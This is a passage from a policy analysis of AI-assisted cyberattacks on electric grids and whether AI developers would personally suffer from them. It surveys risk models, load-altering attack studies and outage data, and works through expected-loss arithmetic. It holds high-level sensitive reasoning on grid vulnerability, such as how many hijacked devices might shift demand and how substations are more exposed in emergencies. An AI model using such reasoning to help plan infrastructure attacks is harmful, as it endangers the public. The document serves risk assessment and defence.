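| GovAI, $100 billion | 100 million | 7 days | 16.8 billion | 6,200 |
| Lloyd's, extreme version | 93 million | 13.8 days | 31 billion | 11,000 |

Accidental blackouts have come much closer to the size of the imagined catastrophes than the cyberattacks in Ukraine did. In the scenarios, only about twice as many people lose power as in the 2003 blackout. Most of the remaining difference is in how long the outage lasts, so a forecast of catastrophe depends mainly on whether attackers could keep the power off for many days.

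### A model of attacks on single utilities

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated how much AI adds to the risk of nine kinds of cyberattack. Murray works at SaferAI, an organization that studies AI risk. The model multiplies four factors:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

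A rise in estimated risk is not evidence that attacks would reach further, because the estimate also rises when attacks become more frequent or more likely to succeed. Suppose five groups each try twice a year to black out a utility, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 billion. The expected loss is $200 million a year. If AI brings in a sixth group and raises the success rate to 3%, the expected loss rises to $360 million a year, although no single attack affects more people.

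In the model, an attack is a series of steps that must all succeed, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. With ten steps, the attack succeeds about 11% of the time if each step has an 80% chance, and about 35% of the time if each has a 90% chance. AI that helps a little with every step could therefore matter more than AI that helps a lot with only one.

Two of the nine cases concern electricity. In the smaller one, state-backed hackers attack a regional utility with about 500,000 customers. Tens of thousands of customers across several counties lose power for hours or days, and the attack also affects hospitals and telephone networks. In the larger case, the target is a company serving seven to nine million customers in several states, and about one million lose power. Murray and colleagues assume that the attackers in both cases hold back to avoid full-scale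 retaliation, which is one reason the scenarios' numbers are so far below those of Lloyd's.

The researchers estimated the four factors without AI from past attacks and expert advice. For one case, ransomware against small businesses, nine human experts then estimated how the factors would change if attackers had AI that could solve hacking problems of a given difficulty. For the other eight cases, including both attacks on electricity, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different security experts. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

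The simulated experts can be compared with real ones in the ransomware case. Their estimates of the chance that a step would succeed differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human estimates of AI's effect on total risk could be more than ten times higher. If the human experts were right, the estimates for electricity may be too low. But nobody knows whether they were right, and one of them predicted that AI would cut a risk factor to a third of its starting value.

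The model's results are mixed on whether AI helps attackers hit larger targets. As AI improves, the number of groups attacking large utilities grows relative to the number attacking small ones, but successful attacks increase less on large utilities than on small ones. The simulated experts explained that the AI of the time could not help much with the sophisticated software flaws needed against a large utility, but that an AI able to solve all the test problems probably could.

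AI has improved a great deal since October 2025. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos later succeeded in 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. The risk model's estimates for more advanced AI are therefore probably more relevant now than its estimates for the AI of October 2025.

Murray and colleagues warn against using their exact numbers for decisions and say they are better suited to comparing risks. The estimates may be too high because they leave out any improvement in defenses and assume that attackers can get around all of an AI model's safeguards. They also don't model extreme events separately, so an expected loss of $100 million a year could mean a $100 million attack every year or a $10 billion attack once a century, and only the second would be a large blackout.

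### Why experts disagree about the same attack

Grid security specialists disagree even about attacks they have studied for years. For *Shedding Light on Inconsistencies in Grid Cybersecurity*, Singer, Pandey and colleagues (2023) surveyed 18 specialists about four threats: hijacked household devices, false sensor readings, substation takeovers and power plant takeovers. The specialists differed widely on how likely the attacks were and how much damage they would do, both in normal conditions and in emergencies.

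Singer and colleagues suspected that the experts were relying on studies that modeled the grid in incompatible ways. *Securing the Grid*, a summary that three of the researchers published through Carnegie Mellon University, describes five common faults in such studies. Some use a simplified grid that does not meet the N-1 criterion. Some give the attacker implausible powers, such as control of every breaker in a region. Many consider only a normal day. Others leave out reserves and automatic disconnections, or model their speed or size incorrectly.

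The researchers then changed these assumptions one at a time in their own simulations. Hijacked household devices became much less dangerous on a realistic grid. But taking over substations became much more dangerous when the grid was already in an emergency, and attackers might need far fewer of them than earlier studies suggested. The second result is more worrying because most of the known blackouts caused by hackers began at substations.

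The argument over household devices shows how much these choices matter. *BlackIoT*, a 2018 Princeton paper by Soltan, Mittal and Poor, proposed that an attacker with control of enough internet-connected air conditioners and heaters could disrupt the grid's frequency by switching them all on at once. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the paper's analysis suggested that a sudden 2% rise in demand might be enough to cause a blackout.

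Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, repeated the exercise on a model of a large North American interconnection that included a real grid's protections, such as the automatic disconnection of customers. In this model, a 1% rise in demand had no effect, and a 10% rise had very little.

Simple arithmetic also supports the skeptics. In the region that Lloyd's studied, 2% of peak demand is about 3,900 megawatts. If each hijacked device uses 3 kilowatts, the attacker needs 1.3 million of them, all in that region and switched off at the time. For 10% of peak demand, the attacker needs about 6.5 million.

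*MaDIoT 2.0* (Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah) later challenged the assumption that existing protections are enough. An attacker who understands the particular grid, and chooses when and where to change demand, can do more damage than one who simply switches everything on. That knowledge is harder to get than a list of hacked air conditioners, but AI might speed up gathering and analyzing it.

Regulators and companies have already acted, although the question is still unsettled. *Survey of Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (2024) reports that one maker's electric car chargers were withdrawn from sale in Britain because of weak security and concern that hackers could use them to attack the grid. The withdrawal was sensible because the chargers needed better security even if the Princeton researchers were wrong about blackouts.

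### Could AI agents remove the coordination constraint?

AI would help with some parts of coordinating a hundred attacks much more than others, and most with the amount of work. Chinese state hackers used Claude against about 30 organizations, which is already within GovAI's range of "dozens", but they did not have to understand machinery or attack them all on the same day.

CSIS argues that AI could put a large attack within reach of terrorist groups and even individuals. Its account opens with a fictional attack in 2030 that disrupts power, banks, flights and telephones together, but it does not estimate how likely such an attack is or how many people it would affect. CSIS also notes that simultaneous damage requires access to many critical networks. Each network that AI helps defend therefore makes such an attack harder.

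Secrecy gets harder as an operation grows. Suppose each intrusion has a 1% chance of being noticed before the day of the attack, independently of the others. With 100 intrusions, the chance that nobody notices any of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 1,000, it is less than 1 in 20,000. To prepare ten times as many sites with the same overall risk, the attackers would have to cut the chance of being noticed at each one to about 0.1%. AI may make them stealthier, but saving labor alone would not.

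A company that finds an intrusion can stop the wider attack only if it recognizes what it has found and warns others. In the Lloyd's scenario, several power companies notice strange network traffic, assume it is a fault, clean the machines and tell nobody. If the first company had investigated and shared its findings, the attack might have failed. Sharing information costs much less than replacing old control equipment, and it becomes more valuable as attackers try to enter more sites.

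Attackers who use one AI model to write the software for a hundred sites also risk a common-cause failure, because the same mistake may appear at all of them. They could test each program on copies of the equipment, but they could not rehearse the collapse of a whole interconnection. They would have to rely on simulations, and even specialists disagree about how to build those.

The hardest part would be keeping the power off for a week, because the attackers would have to respond as engineers in many control rooms disconnected computers, switched to manual control and improvised. AI agents could follow a hundred control rooms at once, which few human teams could do. But they could no longer affect a site once engineers had cut it off from the network. After that, only lasting physical damage, or the fear of it, would keep the site out of service.

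The risk model gives this skepticism some support. Murray and colleagues found that the number of attempts per attacker was not the main reason risk increased in any of the nine cases. The simulated experts' explanations included the greater chance of being caught and a shortage of the computers and accounts needed to run more operations. These opinions come from a language model, so they are weak evidence, but the reasoning is sound.

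AI agents will therefore probably make it practical to prepare attacks on dozens of utilities well before they make it practical to black out 100 million people for a week. That would make GovAI's $10 billion attack more feasible before the larger blackout. The most worrying governments are probably those that can already disrupt small utilities, have too few experts for a large operation, and fear retaliation less than China does. Iran may be one of them. A shortage of skilled people may be the main obstacle for such governments, and AI could make up for much of that shortage.

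## Whether AI developers would be among the victims

In the Lloyd's scenario, 93 million people in the northeastern United States lose power. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, is on a different grid and would keep power. Even an attack on that scale could therefore miss most of the people who build the leading American AI models.

### Where developers work, and on which grid

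*Bay Area's AI Job Growth Offsets Broader Tech Pullback* (2026), a survey by the property company CBRE, counts 751,000 AI workers in the United States and Canada as of June, far more than the leading AI companies employ. The table groups the ten largest metropolitan areas by interconnection.

| Interconnection | Metropolitan areas | AI workers | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western | San Francisco Bay Area (98,699), Seattle (41,591), Los Angeles (28,600) | 168,890 | 22% |
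| Eastern | New York (67,949), Washington (33,515), Toronto (33,419), Boston (27,494), Chicago (21,207), Atlanta (19,576) | 203,160 | 27% |
| Texas | Dallas-Fort Worth | 29,840 | 4% |

On this broad count, the large Eastern cities have more AI workers than the Western ones, but narrower counts favor the West. An older estimate by the venture capital firm SignalFire, reported by GeekWire, put 35% of American AI engineers in Silicon Valley, 23% in Seattle and only 10% in New York. *Unicorn Market Cap 2026* (Gil, 2026) finds that companies within an hour of San Francisco held 91% of the value of the world's privately owned AI companies at the end of 2025. That figure measures company value rather than where people work, and it leaves out publicly traded companies such as Google and Alibaba. Still, the shared-fate argument is about the people building the most advanced models, and most of those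 in the United States probably live around San Francisco Bay.

Google DeepMind is based in London, and Britain runs its own synchronized grid, trading power with its neighbors through direct-current cables. Several leading Chinese developers are in Beijing, while DeepSeek and Alibaba are in Hangzhou, which is on a different synchronized grid from Beijing. A cascading failure could reach both San Francisco and Seattle, but it could not spread from there to London, Beijing or Hangzhou. Some companies operate across these borders. The Chinese developer MiniMax was advertising 16 jobs in San Francisco, according to Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings*.

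The data centers that run the models are often far from the developers' offices. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026). Those data centers are more than 7,000 miles from Amazon's headquarters in Seattle.

### What has already happened nearby

The attack that came closest to blacking out Silicon Valley was physical. On April 16, 2013, gunmen fired on a substation near San Jose for 19 minutes and knocked out 17 large transformers, according to a Wall Street Journal account excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists (2014). Grid operators routed power around the site and asked local plants to generate more. They also urged residents and businesses to use less electricity, as Power Magazine's *Gunfire Damages Key Transmission Hub in California’s Bay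 Area System* reported at the time.

Nobody lost electricity, but thousands of AT&T customers lost internet service because someone had cut a fiber line, according to Tellus Venture (2014). Jon Wellinghoff, a former head of the federal energy regulator, called the attack terrorism and said it could have been disastrous in slightly different circumstances, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on electric grid raises alarm* (2014). He had a point, because the attack came at about one in the morning in April, when demand is low, and repairs took 27 days.

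In a reported cyberattack on a Bay Area water plant in January 2021, someone used a former employee's username and password to delete programs that treated drinking water, according to the Senate Republican Policy Committee (2022). NBC reported that the hacker had "tried to poison" the water, but NDTV notes that the director of the regional intelligence center denied this.

The date and details match a criminal case in Discovery Bay, so this is probably the same incident. The town, at the eastern edge of the Bay Area, has 15,000 people, about one in 500 of the region's residents. *Tracy Resident Charged With Computer Attack On Discovery Bay Water Treatment Facility* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2023) describes the accused as a technician who had maintained the plant's computers for a contractor. *Insider Indicted for Attempting to Sabotage California Water Plant* (Security Boulevard, 2023)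 reports that he got into the plant's system weeks after resigning, and that the contractor said the water service was unaffected. A court gave him six months of home confinement, according to St. Clair's *Technician whose actions threatened safety of Discovery Bay’s water supply sentenced* (2024).

San Francisco's outage of December 2025 did cut off a large part of the city, but it was an accident. A fire broke out at a substation on the Saturday before Christmas. The utility, PG&E, commissioned the firm Exponent to investigate, and Exponent blamed a combination of factors, according to KTVU's *PG&E*. The following figures come from PG&E (2025), except the 9 p.m. figure, which comes from NBC Palm Springs' *Weekend Substation Fire Knocked Out Power to 130,000 in San Francisco* (2025).

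| Time | Customers without power |
|---|---|
| Saturday, about 3 p.m. (peak) | 130,000 |
| Saturday, 9 p.m. | 42,000 |
| Saturday, 11 p.m. | 35,000 |
| Sunday, 7 a.m. | 21,000 |
| Sunday, noon | 17,000 |
| Monday, 5 p.m. | 3,800 |
| Tuesday, 4:31 a.m. | 0 |

If the number changed steadily between these updates, San Francisco lost about 1.4 million customer-hours of electricity, or 10 to 11 hours per customer, because of a fire at one substation. This is slightly more than the highest estimate for Ukraine's 2015 blackout, which was caused by the largest cyberattack on electricity with known figures.

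KTVU's *Power restored to much of San Francisco* (2025) reports that the outage left about a third of the city dark and kept some trains from running through its stations. Waymo suspended its driverless taxis. The outage disrupted Christmas shopping, a basketball game and the ballet, and more than 1,300 people went to a city recreation center for water, snacks and battery chargers. If AI developers' homes were spread across San Francisco like everyone else's, about one in three developers living there lost power at home.

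Seattle's residents have more experience of cyberattacks. In May 2024, ransomware hit the city's public library, which restored the last affected public services on September 4 (The Seattle Public Library, *An update about access to Library technology systems*, 2024). *How Seattle Public Library's cyberattack impacts patrons, students* (Cabahug, 2024) describes two children who lost the tutoring they usually had three afternoons a week.

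That August, ransomware struck the Port of Seattle, which runs Seattle-Tacoma International Airport. The airport's director told senators that staff had moved more than 7,000 bags by hand and written boarding passes on paper (Lyttle, 2024, *Statement of Lance Lyttle, Aviation Managing Director, Seattle-Tacoma International Airport*). Most of the airport's operational systems were back within a week. Lyttle said many travelers had noticed only the blank screens and missing Wi-Fi, though an airport director has reason to reassure people.

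These attacks exposed the data of many more people than they inconvenienced at the airport or library. The Port of Seattle (2025) sent letters to about 90,000 people whose information the attackers had taken. An earlier attack on the city's main cancer center, which Fred Hutch (2023) disclosed in December 2023, involved the data of 2.1 million patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Fred Hutch Cancer Center to invest $13.5M in cybersecurity after hack*. KUOW's *Hundreds of patients receive threatening emails after Fred Hutch cyberattack* reports that hundreds of patients then received threatening emails. Such threats are distressing for a cancer patient, but they are a different harm from losing treatment.

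AI developers in Seattle have therefore probably already been victims of cyberattacks. An engineer there could have lost access to library books in June and waited for a suitcase in August without thinking much about either disruption.

### The odds if location were random

The United States has about 160 million electricity customers and 343 million people. If an outage were equally likely to hit any of them, the chance for one developer would be:

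- Outage of 1 million customers: 1 / 160 = 0.6%
- Outage of 100 million people: 100 / 343 = 29%

A developer would have a 0.6% chance of being in any one outage that hit a million customers, so it would take about 110 separate outages of that size to give the developer an even chance of being in at least one. If each outage lasted a day, the developer's expected time without power would be about nine minutes per outage. For the week-long blackout of 100 million people that GovAI describes, it would be 49 hours, more than 300 times as much.

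Blackouts cover connected areas, so developers who live close together tend to lose power together or not at all. An outage affecting a million customers would cut power to about 2.1 million people, or 0.6% of the US population. But it would affect more than a quarter of Bay Area residents if it were entirely within the Bay Area, and none of them if it were in Ohio.

The 29% is even more misleading for San Francisco. The Western Interconnection serves between 80 and 90 million people, including those in Canada and Mexico. A single cascading failure that cut off 100 million would therefore have to happen on the Eastern grid, and a developer in San Francisco or Seattle would have no chance of losing power in it. For a blackout that large to include them, attackers would need to start failures on more than one grid, perhaps through equipment the grids share.

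### Where attackers aim

Attackers favor some places over others. Many of the American utilities they are known to have entered or disrupted are small, such as those in Littleton, Aliquippa and Braham. Most AI developers live in large metropolitan areas, so they would be at lower risk if attackers prefer small, weak utilities.

Some targets are much more prominent. The American Security Project reports that the FBI identified about 200 infrastructure organizations that Volt Typhoon had broken into, including New York's transit authority, Houston's port and 13 gas pipeline operators. A government that wanted to frighten Americans might well target San Francisco.

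Even a slight preference for famous cities would raise San Franciscans' risk. Suppose an attack can black out 130,000 customers, as the fire did. If the location were random, any one customer's chance of losing power would be 130,000 in 160 million, or about 1 in 1,230. Now suppose the attacker picks at random from ten famous cities, including San Francisco, and blacks out a third of the one chosen. A San Francisco customer's chance is then 1/10 × 1/3, or 1 in 30, which is about 40 times higher. So even if only one attack in 40 hit a famous city and all the others were far away, San Franciscans would still face about the average risk.

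Developers are therefore not obviously safer than other Americans. Living in San Francisco protects them from attacks on small towns and on the Eastern grid, but exposes them to attackers who want publicity. In the July 2026 attacks, at least, the protection outweighed the exposure, because California reported no disruption.

An attacker might also choose San Francisco because AI developers live there. Iranian state media said the drones had struck Amazon's data centers to investigate whether the centers supported American military and intelligence work, and the American Security Project describes activists throwing homemade explosives at data center equipment. Both groups targeted facilities, but if a hostile government decided that the developers themselves were a military asset, past attacks on small waterworks would be a poor guide to the developers' risk.

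### How badly a blackout hurts someone with money

The average tech worker in the Bay Area earns $195,142 a year, according to CBRE. A homeowner on that salary can afford a generator or a battery. But many tech workers rent, and apartment tenants usually can't install either, whatever they earn. By CBRE's figures, the average apartment rent is 19.7% of the average tech wage, or about $3,200 a month.

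Wealthier areas did not obviously get power back sooner when PG&E restored service in San Francisco in December 2025. The last customers to get it back were concentrated in the Presidio, a former army base that is now a park with expensive rental homes, and in the Richmond District, Golden Gate Park and small areas of downtown. Utilities generally give priority to hospitals and other critical sites, then to repairs that reconnect the most customers. In San Francisco, damage to a substation seems to have determined who waited longest. This was only one outage, and richer areas may still usually do better, especially after storms, when crews have to choose among thousands of repairs.

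The main advantage of having money during a blackout is being able to leave. Two thirds of San Francisco still had power, and a hotel room at $300 a night costs the average tech worker less than half a day's pay. PG&E worked with a disability organization to offer hotel rooms and food vouchers to vulnerable customers, who might otherwise have stayed in dark apartments.

Wealth protects people less as a blackout grows. When a third of a city is dark, somebody with a car and a credit card can reach a hotel with power within an hour. In a week-long blackout across several states, the nearest one may be more than a tank of fuel away, and gas pumps need electricity too. Wealth therefore helps most in small outages, which wealthy people have little reason to fear.

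Money offers less protection in an emergency, because someone having a stroke cannot shop around for a hospital with working computers. When ransomware disabled Scripps in San Diego, neighboring emergency departments filled up, and a high salary would not have spared a patient the crowding. Rich patients in London needed matched blood as much as poor ones when hackers stopped Synnovis from testing it.

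Many AI developers are at lower risk because they are young. The extra deaths that Neprash and colleagues found were among mostly older patients, while many AI researchers are in their twenties and thirties. A hospital attack is more likely to endanger a developer's parents than the developer.

### The shared-fate argument, premise by premise

Applied to cyberattacks, the argument needs four premises:

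1. An attack would hit the developers.
2. They expect it to.
3. Their personal loss would be large enough to outweigh what they gain by taking the risk.
4. If they were more careful, the attack would be less likely.

Given the odds above, most attacks on infrastructure are unlikely to deprive any particular developer of an essential service. Software failures that cross borders are more likely to reach developers in several countries on the same day, but so far they have mostly disabled computers that handle information.

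It is hard to know what AI developers expect. OpenAI and Anthropic joined the August warning about AI-enabled attacks, so they evidently take the danger seriously, but people can expect an attack without expecting to lose electricity themselves. Given the record, a San Francisco resident would reasonably worry more about an earthquake than a cyberattack.

The third premise depends on how much of the harm the developer bears. If an attack does total harm H and one developer bears a share s of it, that developer's personal reason to prevent the attack is worth s × H. An easy mistake is to count all of H for anyone who might be a victim.

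If location is random, each American's expected share is 1 in 343 million:

- $10 billion attack: about $29
- $100 billion attack: about $290

The $10 billion attack would cost each developer an expected $29 at the average rate, which is less than 20 minutes' pay at the average Bay Area tech wage. Even if developers lost ten times as much as the average victim, the expected loss would be $290 each. At the average rate, the Bay Area's 98,699 AI workers would together have an expected loss of less than $3 million, and other people would bear more than 99.9% of the harm.

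Even a developer who was certain to lose power for 33 hours in a $10 billion attack would expect to lose only about $200, at GovAI's rate of about $6 per person-hour. These averages obscure deaths, which matter more than spoiled food. But if such an attack killed 1,000 Americans at random, each person's chance of dying in it would be about 1 in 343,000.

A developer also has to multiply the loss from an attack by how much their own caution would reduce the chance of it. Suppose extra safety work makes a $10 billion attack one percentage point less likely. Society gains an expected $100 million, but the developer's own share of that is 29 cents, which is too little to motivate a purely selfish developer to do the work.

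Developers in other countries can bear an even smaller share of the harm. If hackers use a model from Hangzhou to stop a pump in Minnesota, the stoppage doesn't harm the people who trained the model. Lawsuits, reputation and regulation may give a company other reasons for caution, whether or not its staff are among the victims.

In an extinction, one developer's share of the harm would be even smaller, about 1 in 8 billion, but it would be the developer's own life. This makes Rohin Shah's expectation that researchers would correct problems much more plausible for extinction than for a blackout. Shah was also discussing whether AI systems would be safe, and developers can often see when their own system misbehaves. But when a criminal misuses a model, the first sign of trouble may be at a waterworks the developers have never heard of.

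Häggström and the website essay *Making Sense of the Death Race* question whether fear for one's own life is enough to deter people even then, since AI company heads and inventors have carried on despite the risk to themselves. If people accept a personal risk of death for work they believe in, an expected loss of $29 will not stop them.

Häggström's point that developers may think someone else will build the technology anyway is also relevant to the fourth premise, and it is stronger for cyberattacks than for some other dangers. The hackers who used ARTEX mostly chose Chinese models. If an American company tightened its safeguards, it might only send them to a competitor, though the safeguards would still make a difference if its model were much better than the alternatives. In Monterrey, the attacker relied on Claude and GPT, so their developers could at least have slowed the attacker down.

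### Family, country and the worst attacks

A defender of the shared-fate argument could reply that nobody considers only the risk to themselves. Developers have parents, children and friends, who may live in places more exposed than San Francisco. If a developer has five relatives scattered at random around the country, an outage of a million customers has about a 3% chance of hitting at least one of them, compared with 0.6% for the developer alone. For a blackout of 100 million people, the chance of hitting at least one relative is 82%.

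This is a good reply, especially for hospital attacks, since an engineer of 30 may have a parent of 70 who needs urgent care. But counting relatives adds only a few more people's shares of the loss. If the developer cares about each of the five relatives as much as about themselves, the expected personal loss from the $10 billion attack rises from $29 to about $175.

A developer's concern for the rest of the country matters far more than their interest in their own electricity. If they give a stranger's loss even a thousandth of the weight of their own, the $10 billion attack counts as a $10 million loss to them. The true figure is probably much lower, because few people's sympathy grows in proportion to the number of victims, but it can still easily exceed what they would lose from their own outage.

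But a developer with that concern who lived safely in San Francisco would have almost the same reason to prevent a blackout in New York. The reply is therefore an argument for developers' good character, and whether they would be victims themselves hardly matters to it. It is also weaker across borders, because a developer in Beijing who cares deeply about China may not feel the same about the American grid.

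The other reply is that people fear the largest events most, and that averages understate this fear. This has some merit, because a week without power is much worse than seven separate days without it, and in a blackout across the West people could no longer easily use money to escape the effects. A developer might reasonably work hard to prevent such a blackout while ignoring the risk of another one-day outage.

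That fear should depend on how likely the attack is. If a week-long blackout of 100 million people had a 1% chance of happening each year, and its location were random, a developer would have a 0.3% chance each year of being in it. That risk is enough to justify buying water and batteries, but it is a weak reason to delay a new model, particularly for someone who thinks a competitor would release a similar one anyway.

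The fear of the largest attacks is most convincing when the blackout is part of a war. A government willing to black out both the Eastern and Western grids would probably already be fighting the United States, and San Francisco could then face dangers much worse than a power cut. An AI developer would have strong personal reasons to prevent such a war, but safeguards on an AI model would do little to stop a government that had already decided to fight and already had hackers and hidden access to the grids.
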